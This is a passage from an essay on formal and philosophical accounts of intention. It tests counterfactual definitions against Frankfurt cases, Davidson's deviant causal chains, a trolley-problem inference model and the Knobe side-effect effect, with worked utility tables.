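The second step is necessary because the definition can't distinguish the shooter from somebody whose shot did nothing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. Suppose one marksman wants the prisoner dead and has the same values as the shooter. If he fires, the prisoner dies, which is worth 9.5. If he holds fire, the prisoner dies unless his was the live rifle, which is worth 9. These are the same figures as before, so he intentionally causes the death only if his rifle is the live one. This is the right answer for the marksman, because a blank can't have killed the prisoner. The table compares the settings in which the victim would have died anyway.

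| What happens | Is the agent's shot a cause of the death? | Does he intentionally cause it under the 2024 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Both bullets strike at once | Part of a cause | No |
| His bullet strikes first | Yes | No |
| The other bullet strikes first | No | No |
| His rifle holds a blank | No | No |

The second row is a case of preemption like Suzy's throw. The shooter's bullet alone kills the victim, as he wanted, but the definition does not count the death as something he intentionally caused. This is consistent with Ward and colleagues' theorem, which states only that intention implies causation, not the reverse. An agent can therefore want an outcome, act to get it and be its actual cause without satisfying the definition.

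We could change the definition so that it gives the same result in all settings the agent can't tell apart when he acts. The shooter would then count as intentionally causing the death in both settings. But the spy can't tell whether his signals arrive, so he would also count as intentionally causing a submarine to enter the minefield when it never received his signal and went there by chance. The third version of the definition was meant to rule this out.

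Adding an alternative works better. Suppose the shooter could also warn the victim, who would then escape both shooters. Warning him is worth 0. If we guarantee the death only where the other shooter would have hit, warning is worth 9, which is less than 9.5. If we guarantee it in both settings, warning is worth 10. The shooter therefore intentionally causes the death in every setting, compared with warning the victim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the reference set to include the moral option, so this choice isn't ad hoc. However, a marksman who could have halted the execution would then intentionally cause the prisoner's death even when firing a blank. The comparison explains why the agent let the victim die, which is not quite the same as why he fired.

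### Jones, Black and Smith

The best-known case of preemption in moral philosophy comes from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Everyday excuses like "I had no choice" seem to rely on this principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020).

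In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones poisons Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink without Black's help, and Smith dies. Jones seems responsible for the death, although he would have killed Smith even if he hadn't poisoned the drink.

In many versions, Jones doesn't know that Black is there, which makes his intention easy to identify. In Jones's subjective model, Smith dies only if Jones poisons the drink. If Smith's death were guaranteed, Jones would not need to poison the drink, so he intends the death.

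The case becomes a test of the definitions if Jones knows about Black and is certain that Black would succeed. The equations are then:

Black persuades Jones = 1 if Jones does not poison Smith, otherwise 0
Jones shoots = Black persuades Jones
Smith dies = 1 if Jones poisons or shoots him, otherwise 0

The model treats the shooting as a result of Black's persuasion rather than a second decision by Jones. The calculation would be the same if Black shot Smith himself and made Jones bear the consequences.

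Suppose Jones values Smith's death at 10, having to shoot at −5, and using the poison at 0. Poisoning is worth 10 and not poisoning is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If we guarantee only the death, Black still makes Jones shoot, so not poisoning is worth 5. If we guarantee only that there is no shot, Smith survives and not poisoning is worth 0. If we guarantee both, not poisoning is worth 10, the same as poisoning. The death and the absence of a shot form a minimal set, so Jones intends both under either definition, even though Smith dies whichever option Jones chooses.

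This may look like a mistake if we consider only Jones's reason for preferring poison, which was to avoid the gun. His attitude to the death also matters, as we can see by changing that attitude. The table gives the value of not poisoning under each guarantee.

| Value of the death to Jones | Poisoning | Nothing guaranteed | Death | No shot | Both | What he intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
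| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | The death and no shot |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | No shot |
| −3 | −3 | −8 | −8 | 0 | −3 | No shot |

If Jones regrets the death, he poisons Smith only because he would otherwise have to shoot him, and without the gun he would leave Smith alone. If Jones wants the death, he would poison Smith even without the gun, and more eagerly, since Smith would otherwise live. The definition correctly distinguishes the two cases, even though in both Jones poisons Smith and can't change whether Smith dies.

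A case in which the agent has better motives supports the same verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who votes for a candidate whom the army will install if the candidate loses. Suppose the man knows this, his vote will decide the election, and he values having the candidate in office at 10 and a coup at −5, the same figures as for Jones. If we asked him why he voted, he would say that he wanted his candidate in office, elected by the voters. It would be strange to insist that he intended only to prevent a coup.

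### Where the corollary fails

This result conflicts with Ward and colleagues' corollary about outcomes that would be the same under all the agent's policies. Smith dies under both of Jones's policies, so the corollary implies that Jones does not intentionally cause the death, but their definition implies that he does. The example meets the assumptions of their proofs, since it has one decision and no background facts that depend on each other.

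The corollary relies on the paper's theorem about actual causes, whose proof relies on the claim that the outcome must be different under the alternative policy. This claim is false for Jones, because without any guarantees Smith would die under the alternative too. But if we guarantee that there is no shot, Smith would survive unless we also guaranteed his death, so we can't leave his death out of the guarantees.

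The theorem itself survives, because the definition of actual cause allows us to hold other facts as they were. The published proof holds none of them fixed. We can repair it as follows:

1. Take the minimal set that shows the agent intentionally causes the outcome in a setting. Apart from the outcome, hold every variable that the set fixes in that setting at its actual value.
2. Suppose the alternative policy would then have led to the same outcome. Guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, so a smaller set would work just as well.
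3. The set is minimal, so this is impossible. With those facts held fixed, the alternative must lead to a different outcome.
4. The agent's decision therefore meets the condition for being an actual cause.

In Jones's case, we hold fixed the fact that he did not shoot. If he had not poisoned Smith either, Smith would have lived, so the poisoning is an actual cause of the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same conclusion by holding fixed the fact that Black did not persuade Jones.

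The corollary can't be repaired in the same way. Its proof assumes that if an outcome would be the same whatever the agent decided, the decision is not an actual cause of it. By that reasoning, Suzy's throw would not have caused the bottle to shatter. The conclusion needs the stronger condition that the outcome would be the same under every policy even if we held any other facts at their actual values. The example of the recommender's sleeping user meets this condition, because the app keeps running whatever the recommender shows, and no fact about the user's evening changes that. The corollary therefore works in the case Ward and colleagues wanted it for, where the agent has no influence at all, but it fails when the agent can influence how something happens without being able to influence whether it happens.

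A defender of the corollary could remove the conflict by giving death by poison and death by shooting separate values in the model, so that Jones's choice changes the outcome. But this would misdescribe what Jones wants, because he dislikes having to shoot but otherwise doesn't care how Smith dies. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* considers a similar change to the story of Suzy and Billy, with separate values for a bottle shattered by Suzy's rock and one shattered by Billy's, and concludes that this "borders on cheating", because it builds the answer into the model.

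### When the backup costs nothing

Jones counts as intending the death only because he would rather not shoot. If he did not mind shooting, poisoning and not poisoning would both be worth 10. Because they would be equal before we guarantee anything, the only minimal set would be empty, and he would count as intending nothing by the poisoning. This is the problem of ties again, but it is harder to avoid here.

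Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Jones intends to kill Smith even if he is certain that Black would otherwise make him do so. Under their own definition, this is true only if Jones prefers poisoning Smith to what Black would make him do. If he is indifferent, he still counts as intending to poison Smith, because an intended action only has to be at least as good as the alternatives, but he does not count as intending Smith to die from it.

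A little doubt about whether Black would succeed changes the answer. Suppose Jones thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Black would fail. If shooting doesn't reduce Jones's utility, not poisoning is worth 5, and guaranteeing the death where Black would fail raises this to 10. Under the 2024 definition, Jones then intentionally causes the death only in the setting where Black would fail, like the shooter whose partner might miss. If shooting reduces his utility by 5, not poisoning is worth 2.5. Raising this to 10 requires guaranteeing the death in both settings and also removing the shot where Black would succeed. Jones therefore intentionally causes the death in both settings.

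| What Jones believes about Black | Shooting costs nothing | Shooting costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black is certain to succeed | He does not intentionally cause the death | He intentionally causes the death |
| Black has a 50 per cent chance | Only where Black would fail | In both settings |

The top left answer is the hardest to accept. Jones poisons Smith's drink only because he wants Smith dead. In the two shooters' case we could add the option of warning the victim, but Frankfurt's story leaves Jones no option that would save Smith. We cannot add one, because the definitions allow only alternatives that are available to the agent.

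An indifferent Jones has no reason to poison Smith rather than wait for Black, but he does have a reason to poison Smith, which is that it will kill him. Having an equally good backup doesn't remove that reason, just as a second bus to work doesn't remove a commuter's reason for catching the first. The counterfactual test identifies reasons by what they contribute to a choice between options, so it can't identify a reason that supports every option equally. When not poisoning is the only alternative, the test can show only that Jones has no reason to prefer poisoning Smith to waiting for Black.

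## Accidental success and the wrong causal route

When two bullets strike a man at once, we can say that each shooter intended the death and helped to cause it, but these two conditions are not always enough to make a killing intentional. Suppose a man shoots at someone he wants dead and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man intended the death and his shot caused it, but only by luck. Most people would deny that he killed the victim intentionally.

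Davidson (2001) credits the example to Daniel Bennett in *Essays on Actions and Events*. Davidson discusses it because it threatens his own causal theory of action, which holds that an agent's reason for acting also causes the action.

### Why reasons should be causes

Davidson first defended the theory in a 1963 paper. He takes a reason to be a desire (or other favourable attitude) towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. For example, Bob wants to do something that will bring him money, and believes that burning the garage will. This desire and belief show why the fire appealed to Bob, and according to Davidson they also caused him to light it.

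Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought reasons and causes explain things in different ways. One of them, A. I. Melden, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Saying that the driver is signalling redescribes the movement so that we see its point, and Melden thought causes were irrelevant to this kind of understanding. Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes an action, but replies that we often redescribe events by mentioning their causes, as when we call an injury a burn. He adds that the driver might know that he ought to signal, know how to do it and raise his arm, but not for that reason. Signalling explains the movement only if he raised his arm because he wanted to signal, and Davidson thinks we can make sense of this "because" only as a causal claim.

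The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the argument with Larry, who wants both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get either at Gus the Barber's. Suppose he goes there only because he wants the haircut. Either desire would make sense of the trip, so something else must make the haircut his reason for going. Davidson's answer is that only the desire for a haircut caused him to go. Philosophers call the demand for another answer "Davidson's challenge".

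One answer uses counterfactuals. Löhrer and Sehon, who explain actions by goals rather than causes, give the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. Health was her reason if she would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had not been healthy.

The counterfactual test of intention does not answer Davidson in the same way, because the formal definitions calculate what an agent would do from everything the agent wants. Suppose the haircut and the soda are each worth 10 to Larry and the trip itself is worth -1, so that going is worth 19. Staying at home is worth 10 if we guarantee one of them and 20 if we guarantee both, so he would stay only if we guaranteed both. Larry therefore counts as intending to get both, although we supposed that the soda had nothing to do with his going. We could leave the soda out of his utilities only if we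 already knew which desire made him go.

Davidson raises a related objection to Paul Churchland's proposed law of action, under which people do what they believe is the best way to get what they want, provided they are able to and have no overriding desire. Davidson says that someone might meet all these conditions but fail to put the desire and the belief together. The formal definitions avoid this problem by assuming an agent that always acts on the sum of its reasons.

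### The climber, the nephew and the pigs

In 1963 Davidson hoped that somebody could state exactly when an action is intentional. By 1973, in "Freedom to Act", he had given up this hope because of his own example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause him to let go, but he does not do it intentionally.

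In both this case and Bennett's, a deviant causal chain leads from the agent's attitudes to the result he wanted, but the chains go wrong in different places. The climber's attitudes cause the movement of his hand in the wrong way, so he has hardly acted at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "primary deviance". The man with the gun pulls the trigger just as he meant to, but the chain goes wrong between the shot and the death, which is "secondary deviance".

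Roderick Chisholm gives an example similar to that of the climber. Louis is driving to his uncle's house, where he plans to kill him. Thinking about the plan agitates Louis so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The plan led to the death Louis wanted, but only by making him drive badly.

### Whether the climber had a choice

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the climber did not intend to let go, because they require an intended action to have had an alternative, and by the time he let go he had none. If he had stayed calm and let go at the same moment, he would have had other options, and he would have intended to let go.

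This gives the right answer, but only because the modeller has decided that the climber had no choice. Suppose being rid of the weight is worth 10 to him and his companion's death is worth −4, so letting go is worth 6 and holding on 0. If the model includes both options, letting go meets every condition for an intended action. It also passes the counterfactual test, since holding on would be worth 10 if the weight were certain to disappear anyway, perhaps because the companion had found a foothold. The definition doesn't specify whether the model should include the option of holding on.

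An agent can also act intentionally without having an alternative. Suppose a calm climber lets go of his rope on purpose just before a falling rock would have knocked it out of his hand. He would have lost the rope whatever he decided, but he let go intentionally. Davidson says that in such cases, whether the agent does the thing intentionally depends on him, even if it would have happened anyway. To give the climber an alternative, we would have to treat deliberately letting go and losing the rope as different actions, which is the distinction we wanted the definition to explain.

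A better defence is to model the climber's decision separately from the movement of his hand. The formal definitions identify the reason for a decision, and the climber in Davidson's story never decides to let go.

But we can change the story so that the deviance comes after the decision. Suppose the climber does decide to let go, and the horror of having decided makes his hand go limp before he can open it. The equations are:

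Nerve fails = Decides to let go
Hand opens = Nerve fails

When a climber lets go in the normal way, the decision opens the hand through a signal to the muscles instead of a loss of nerve. In both cases the hand opens if and only if the climber decides to let go, so every comparison of expected utilities gives the same result. Both climbers intend to be rid of the weight, and each climber's decision is an actual cause of the hand's opening. Only the normal climber lets go intentionally, but the definitions cannot distinguish the two cases because they depend only on a decision's effects, not on the causal route to them.

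### What the nephew believed

The result is different for the nephew, Louis. Suppose Louis values his uncle's death at 100 and a stranger's at −50, and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the pedestrian is his uncle. Running the pedestrian over is worth about −50 to him, and missing the pedestrian is worth 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that Louis did not intend to run over the pedestrian, and so did not intend his uncle to die in that way. Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion, because the pedestrian and the uncle are two different people in Louis's subjective model.

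Chisholm's story contains two accidents, though. Louis is wrong about who the pedestrian is, and he loses control of the car. Suppose he recognises his uncle in the road, still means to poison him that evening, and is so agitated by the sight that he swerves into him. If he would be just as happy for his uncle to die now, running him over has the highest expected utility. Louis's beliefs then no longer explain why the killing is unintentional, but it still is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would have to say, as they do of the climber, that he had no alternative once he had lost control. The answer about belief works for Chisholm's original story, but it doesn't solve the problem of deviance.

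### Working out the pigs

Beliefs also settle Bennett's original case. If the man with the gun has never thought about pigs, his subjective model contains no setting in which they kill the victim, so under Ward and colleagues' definition he can't intentionally cause that death. The case is harder if he knows about the pigs and thinks there is a small chance they will kill the victim.

Suppose he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his bullet will kill the victim, and a 1 per cent chance that it will miss and the pigs will kill the victim instead. The death is worth 10 to him, so shooting is worth 8.1 minus the disutility of the effort and risk. The table gives the value of not shooting when we guarantee the death in various settings.

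| Settings where the death is guaranteed | Not shooting |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The pigs would kill | 0.1 |
| The bullet would hit | 8 |
| Both | 8.1 |

If shooting lowers his utility by 1, its net expected utility is 7.1. If the death is guaranteed only where the bullet would hit, not shooting is already better than shooting, so the setting with the pigs is not in any minimal set. He therefore does not intentionally cause the death if the pigs kill the victim, which is the answer we want.

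If shooting costs only 0.05, it is worth 8.05. Guaranteeing the death where the bullet would hit is no longer quite enough, so we also have to include the setting with the pigs. He now intentionally causes the death even when the pigs trample the victim. The result changes when the cost of shooting is 0.1, which is the amount the pigs add to the value of the shot. Bad weather changed what the woman intended to get at the bakery for the same reason.

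A high cost does not reliably prevent this result, because it also depends on how finely we divide the settings, as it did for the surgeon. If we split the setting where the bullet hits into eighty equally likely ones, the death under the pigs counts as intentional even when shooting costs 1.

The figures measure how much each causal route contributed to the man's reason for shooting, but not whether he controlled that route. One could still defend the definition's answer at the lower cost, since he knew about the pigs, welcomed the extra chance, and would have fired for that chance alone, which was worth 0.1 against a cost of 0.05. But suppose the 1 per cent were instead the chance that the bullet would miss its direct line and kill the victim by bouncing off a wall, as the man had carefully calculated. The figures and the definition's verdicts would be the same, even though a skilled rebound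 is much more like something he did intentionally than a stampede is.

Under the 2018 definition, the man intends to bring about the victim's death by shooting at either cost, because the definition doesn't treat the death in each setting as a separate outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this kind of intention prospective, meaning that we judge it from what the agent believed and wanted before acting. Whether the death then came about in the right way is a retrospective question, which this part of their definition does not address.

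### Following the plan

David Armstrong proposed that a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent's practical reasoning said it would. The man with the gun reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, and that the bullet would hit the victim and kill him. The stampede was not part of that reasoning. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser have defended a similar condition, that the agent must be following a plan.

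In a causal model, this would mean checking both the result and the variables between the decision and the result. On the figures above, about 99 per cent of the man's chance of success came from the bullet. If his plan is the route he thought would almost certainly be the one to work, the death under the pigs is not part of the plan, whatever the shot costs. The condition therefore improves on both formal definitions in this case.

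It is hard to say how closely events must match the plan for an action to be intentional. A bullet aimed at the heart may hit the head, and the killing is still intentional. Mele and Moser's full analysis, quoted in Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, requires that the actual process not "diverge significantly" from the one the agent's evidence pointed to, unless the success shows reliable skill. It also requires the route to be a reliable means to the result. This second requirement seems to imply that an assassin who knows he will probably miss but happens to hit does not kill intentionally, although the law would convict him. The analysis uses the word "suitably" five times, which suggests that it divides Davidson's problem into smaller parts without fully solving it.

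Requiring events to match the agent's plan does not resolve the case of the climber who decides to let go. He planned to open his hand and drop the weight, and both happened. We could also require the plan to include the correct route from his decision to his muscles, but few people have any idea what that route is.

Davidson was unsure whether Armstrong's proposal could handle the pigs example, but he thought the problem of wrong causal routes inside the agent was insurmountable. If we add that the climber's attitudes must first cause him to want to loosen his hold, we still have to ask how they caused that desire and how the desire caused his hand to loosen. Either step could go wrong in the same way.

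### Guiding the movement

Several philosophers have tried to specify how an intention must cause a movement for the action to be intentional. Mele suggests that the intention must be the action's proximate cause, with nothing in between. This rules out the climber's case, because his nerves come between his intention and the movement. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between any intention and the movement of a hand. A defender of the condition can count these as part of the action, but must then explain why an attack of nerves isn't part of it too.

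Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop look instead at whether the movement is sensitive to circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this idea to the climber by changing the story in two ways.

| Change | A climber who lets go on purpose | The unnerved climber |
|---|---|---|
| The rope is stickier than usual | Opens his hand further | His hand moves as before |
| He realises that a latch fastens the rope to his hips | Changes what he does, since letting go won't drop the weight | His hand moves as before |

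This repair fits well with a causal model because we can check it by intervention. The counterfactual test guarantees the outcome, whereas a test of guidance would put an obstacle in the way and check whether the movement changes to get around it. The climber whose decision makes his hand go limp passes the counterfactual test but fails the guidance test, so the two tests together distinguish him from the climber who lets go normally.

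On Harry Frankfurt's account, guidance does not require the agent to make any corrections. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. He is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to intervene, so guidance again depends on what would happen under other circumstances.

The idea of guidance is harder to apply once the agent's movement is over. A marksman cannot correct a bullet in flight, yet we say that he hits his target intentionally. It may help to consider the shot as a whole. If the victim had been standing a metre to the left, the marksman would have aimed further left and the bullet would have gone there. The pigs' path, however, did not depend on where he aimed. This difference also distinguishes the stampede from the calculated rebound, which the probabilities alone could not do.

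Di Nucci thinks these cases should lead us to abandon the causal theory. He argues that we find them convincing only because the agents lack control. If control is necessary for action, then being caused by beliefs, desires and intentions can't be enough to make a movement an action. He prefers to build on Frankfurt's notion of guidance, which he thinks doesn't require such mental states as causes.

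Di Nucci admits that the argument is not decisive, because a causal theorist might explain control in terms of the right sort of causes. His alternative also faces a version of Davidson's problem. Frankfurt recognises that some mechanisms correct a movement without the agent guiding it. The reflexes that keep a sleeping person breathing are presumably an example. To show that the climber himself guides his hand, we need to explain what makes a mechanism his, and the obvious answer, that it carries out his intention, is a causal claim.

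### Asking for less

A more modest repair restricts the definition to the intention with which an agent acts, which is all that Ward and colleagues set out to define. On that reading, the man with the gun fired with the intention of killing, and whether a death caused by the pigs counts as intentional is a further question that the definition doesn't have to answer. The climber who decides to let go likewise decides with the intention of being rid of the weight, whatever happens to his grip afterwards.

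This is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the account. The definition covers when an agent "intentionally causes" an outcome in a particular setting, and the account uses settings partly to exclude lucky successes, such as the submarine that sails into the minefield without receiving the spy's signal. But this excludes only luck that doesn't depend on the agent's choice. It would be clearer to use the test only to find out what the agent was aiming at, then check separately that the action caused the result and that the agent had enough control over how it came about.

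The restriction doesn't resolve all of Davidson's concerns, either. In his later paper "Intending", he says that someone acts with a certain intention if attitudes that make sense of the action caused it "in the right way", and he calls this account incomplete and unsatisfactory. He did not conclude that the causal theory was false, and he thought it still informative to know that intentional actions have causes of a certain kind, even if nobody can specify the kind without mentioning intention. But for Davidson the problem already arises for the intention with which someone acts. Larry went to the barber with the intention of getting a haircut, not cream soda. A definition that starts from everything Larry wanted cannot explain why, even if nothing goes wrong on the way to the shop.

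## How people infer intentions and judge permissibility

Larry wanted both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and we couldn't tell from his desires alone which one he went to the barber for. People answer questions like this every day, usually with even less information, and their answers affect whom they blame. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) describe someone who raises her hand and hits a person who has just stood up. Observers may blame her more if she raised it to hit that person than if she only wanted to answer a question.

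*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a mathematical model of how people infer intentions and judge permissibility, and compares it with people's answers to trolley problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later revised the paper's definition of intention.

### Removing an outcome

The model uses an influence diagram, a causal model whose nodes represent decisions, states of the world, and utilities. Solving the diagram means finding the policy with the highest expected utility. The model subtracts a small amount of utility for departing from the default, such as throwing a switch instead of letting the trolley run on.

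To find out what an agent intends, we first identify her best policy and take the outcome of that policy with the highest product of utility and probability. Her intention is the smallest set of nodes in that outcome whose removal from the diagram would change her best policy.

In the basic trolley problem, with the same values as before, throwing the switch is worth 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 to the agent and doing nothing is worth 0. If we remove the man on the side track from the diagram, throwing the switch is worth 4.9, so she still does it. If we remove the five, it is worth −1.1, so she doesn't. She therefore intends to save the five, and the man's death is a side effect.

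This resembles Duff's test more than the counterfactual test, because it removes the outcome instead of guaranteeing it. If the benefits add up and the only alternative is to do nothing, removing the outcome and guaranteeing it give the same answer except in a tie, since subtracting a benefit from the action has the same effect as adding it to the alternative. The two methods disagree about Bennett's bomber, who needs civilians only to appear dead. He would still fly if we removed their deaths and left the appearance of death, so under the 2015 definition he does not intend to kill them.

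The 2015 definition also has the problem of the disastrous alternative. Suppose a driver takes the road to work, but would have cut across a crowded square if nobody had been in it. The definition counts him as intending that the people in the square live.

Multiplying utility by probability causes a separate problem when every outcome is bad. Suppose an agent's best policy leads to a loss of 10 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 20 with probability 0.1. The products are −9 and −2, so the loss of 20 ranks as the best foreseen outcome even though it is worse and less likely. Adding 100 to every utility would reverse this ranking without changing the agent's choices. The 2018 and 2024 definitions don't use this step.

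An advantage of the 2015 model is that it can include several decisions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trolley heading for one person. One switch would divert it towards five people, and a second would then send it onto an empty track. They expect people to judge it permissible to throw the first switch, because people will assume that the agent plans to throw the second. Under the definition, she intends to save both the one and the five, although the five were in no danger until she threw the first switch.

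### Working back from a choice

Observers don't usually know what an agent values, so the model considers many possibilities. Let A be the action, I the agent's intention, D her desires, and N the norm she follows about whether loved ones matter more than strangers. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, the probability of each combination of I, D and N after seeing A is proportional to:

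P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I)

P(D, N) is the probability the observer gave to those desires and that norm before seeing the action. A computer repeatedly picks desires and a norm at random, works out what an agent with them would do and intend, and discards any agent that would have acted differently from the real one. The proportion of the remaining agents who meant to kill is the estimated probability that the real agent meant to kill.

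Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set a 10 per cent chance that an agent wants everyone dead. Otherwise, for each track, there is a 5 per cent chance that he wants the people on it dead. They also set a 55 per cent chance that he follows the norm of favouring loved ones, in which case his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers.

The model then combines the inferred intention with the consequences:

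permissibility = 0.8 × f(1 − probability of intending harm) + 0.2 × g(lives saved − lives lost)

Here f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−7(x − 0.7))) and g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.3x)) are S-shaped curves that convert their inputs to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results of these settings for five cases in which the agent diverts the trolley from the main track to the side track. For simplicity, the calculation omits the random noise that the full model adds to each value. Including that noise would make the figures less extreme.

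| Main track | Side track | Probability he meant to kill | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strangers | One stranger | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Two strangers | One stranger | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Two strangers | His brother | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| His brother | Two strangers | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| One stranger | Two strangers | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The same number of people die in the last two rows. Nobody who valued all three strangers' lives equally would kill two of them to save one, so the agent in the last row must want the two dead. If the person he saves is his brother, he may just value his brother's life more. Kinship has the opposite effect in the third row, where an agent who kills his brother to save two strangers may value all lives equally, or may have wanted his brother dead.

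### How well the model fits

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and described a man named Hank who throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. The study used all 11 arrangements with a single person on at least one track. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it "in order to" kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether he valued all lives equally or only his loved ones.

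Participants found Hank's action more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. For a given number of lives saved, they found it less permissible to kill the brother than a stranger. They also found it less permissible to save the brother when more strangers died as a result. In every arrangement, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill people, though he did both with the same switch. They most often inferred an intention to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he killed his brother.

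The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers, and a version with three adjustable parameters reached 0.95. This is a close fit, but the researchers tuned the parameters to the same answers they were predicting, and every arrangement was a variation on one story. For the looping trolley, where the model implies that the agent intends the hit but not the death, they relied on earlier findings that people approve of it less.

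The fit also doesn't show that people judge intention before permissibility. Someone who disapproved of Hank's action might be more inclined to think that he meant to kill. The most famous experiment on intentional action suggests that moral judgements can influence judgements about intention in this way.

### The chairman

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president tells him that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. The second story replaces "harm" with "help". Knobe repeated the experiment on 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who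 orders his squad up a hill, knowing that this will move the soldiers into enemy fire or, in the other version, out of it.

| Story | Called the harm intentional | Called the benefit intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant | 77% | 30% |

The difference is now called the side-effect effect or the Knobe effect. *The Knobe Effect*, an early review, lists replications with other stories and across cultures and ages.

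By the counterfactual test, the harm and the benefit are both side effects, because the chairman would have started the program even if the same harm or benefit had been certain to happen without it. The formal definitions of Ward and colleagues concern the intention with which somebody acts, whereas Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Bratman had already argued that people can do something intentionally without intending it, so Knobe's findings don't refute those definitions.

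But it does rule out some simple accounts of how the two notions are related. If foreseeing an effect were enough to bring it about intentionally, the chairman would have helped the environment intentionally. If intending the effect were necessary, he would not have harmed the environment intentionally. His beliefs and his indifference are the same in both stories, so neither can explain why most people judge the stories differently.

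### Explaining the asymmetry

Knobe suggested that blame might explain why people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave an average of 4.8 for blame in the harmful versions but only 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (r = 0.53). The correlation doesn't show which judgement comes first, and people might blame someone more because they already think he acted intentionally.

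There are many other explanations, and some researchers think the effect reveals little about the concept itself. They variously suggest that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, because strong emotions distort their judgement, or because denying it would seem to excuse him. Adams and Steadman hold a view of the last kind, but Knobe notes in a reply that they do not dispute that moral considerations affect how people use the word.

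Edouard Machery thinks that people call a side effect intentional when the agent accepts it as a drawback of getting something else. In his nonmoral example, a customer orders an extra-large drink and has to pay a dollar more for it. Most people say he pays the extra dollar intentionally, though paying it was not his goal. Uttich and Lombrozo argue that we learn more about a person's attitudes when they break a norm than when they follow one. Others think that "intentionally" has several meanings, such as having a motive for something and knowing that it will happen, and that the context determines which one people use.

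Quillien and German (2021) propose in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* that people consider an outcome intentional if the agent's attitude towards it caused it in the usual way, by affecting the agent's decision. An attitude here is how much the agent values or dislikes the outcome, so indifference counts too.

Suppose the chairman values the profits at 10 and the environment at v, so the harmful program is worth 10 − v to him and the helpful one is worth 10 + v. He starts the harmful program if v is below 10, and the helpful one if v is above −10. He doesn't care about the environment, so v is 0 and he would start either program. Most people think he ought to care, so the alternative they imagine is a chairman with a higher v. If v were 20, he would reject the harmful program but still start the helpful one. His indifference therefore seems to affect whether the harm happens, but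 not whether the benefit does. He would have to hate the environment to turn down the helpful program, and people are less likely to imagine that.

The counterfactual test guarantees the outcome, whereas Quillien and German's account changes what the agent wants and checks whether the outcome would have been different. The two usually give the same result for an agent's goals, but they can differ on side effects, because someone who had cared more about a side effect might not have acted.

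### The evidence for a causal account

Quillien and German tested this account in six studies. In the simplest, 195 people read 19 sentences such as "Anne watered her new plants" and "Anne was sweating". Some rated how intentional each event was, and others rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.96.

They also repeated the chairman experiment with 198 people, adding a question about whether his not caring about the environment caused the result. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average answers were:

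| Question | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? | 7.26 | 3.06 |
| Did his not caring cause it? | 7.23 | 4.42 |

Answers to the causal question showed the same kind of asymmetry, but smaller. Quillien and German admit that this isn't strong evidence for their account, because researchers have found similar effects for many other judgements, including whether the chairman knew about the harm. So they needed a prediction that other theories would not make.

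In one story, a committee of two votes on funding requests. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no. This time both vote yes, and a professor gets new computers. In one version the request needs both votes, and in the other it needs only one. Because Mr A would normally have voted yes anyway, Mr B's surprising vote seems decisive when both votes are needed and unimportant when one is enough. The account therefore predicts that people will consider Mr B's contribution more intentional than Mr A's in the first version and less intentional in the second.

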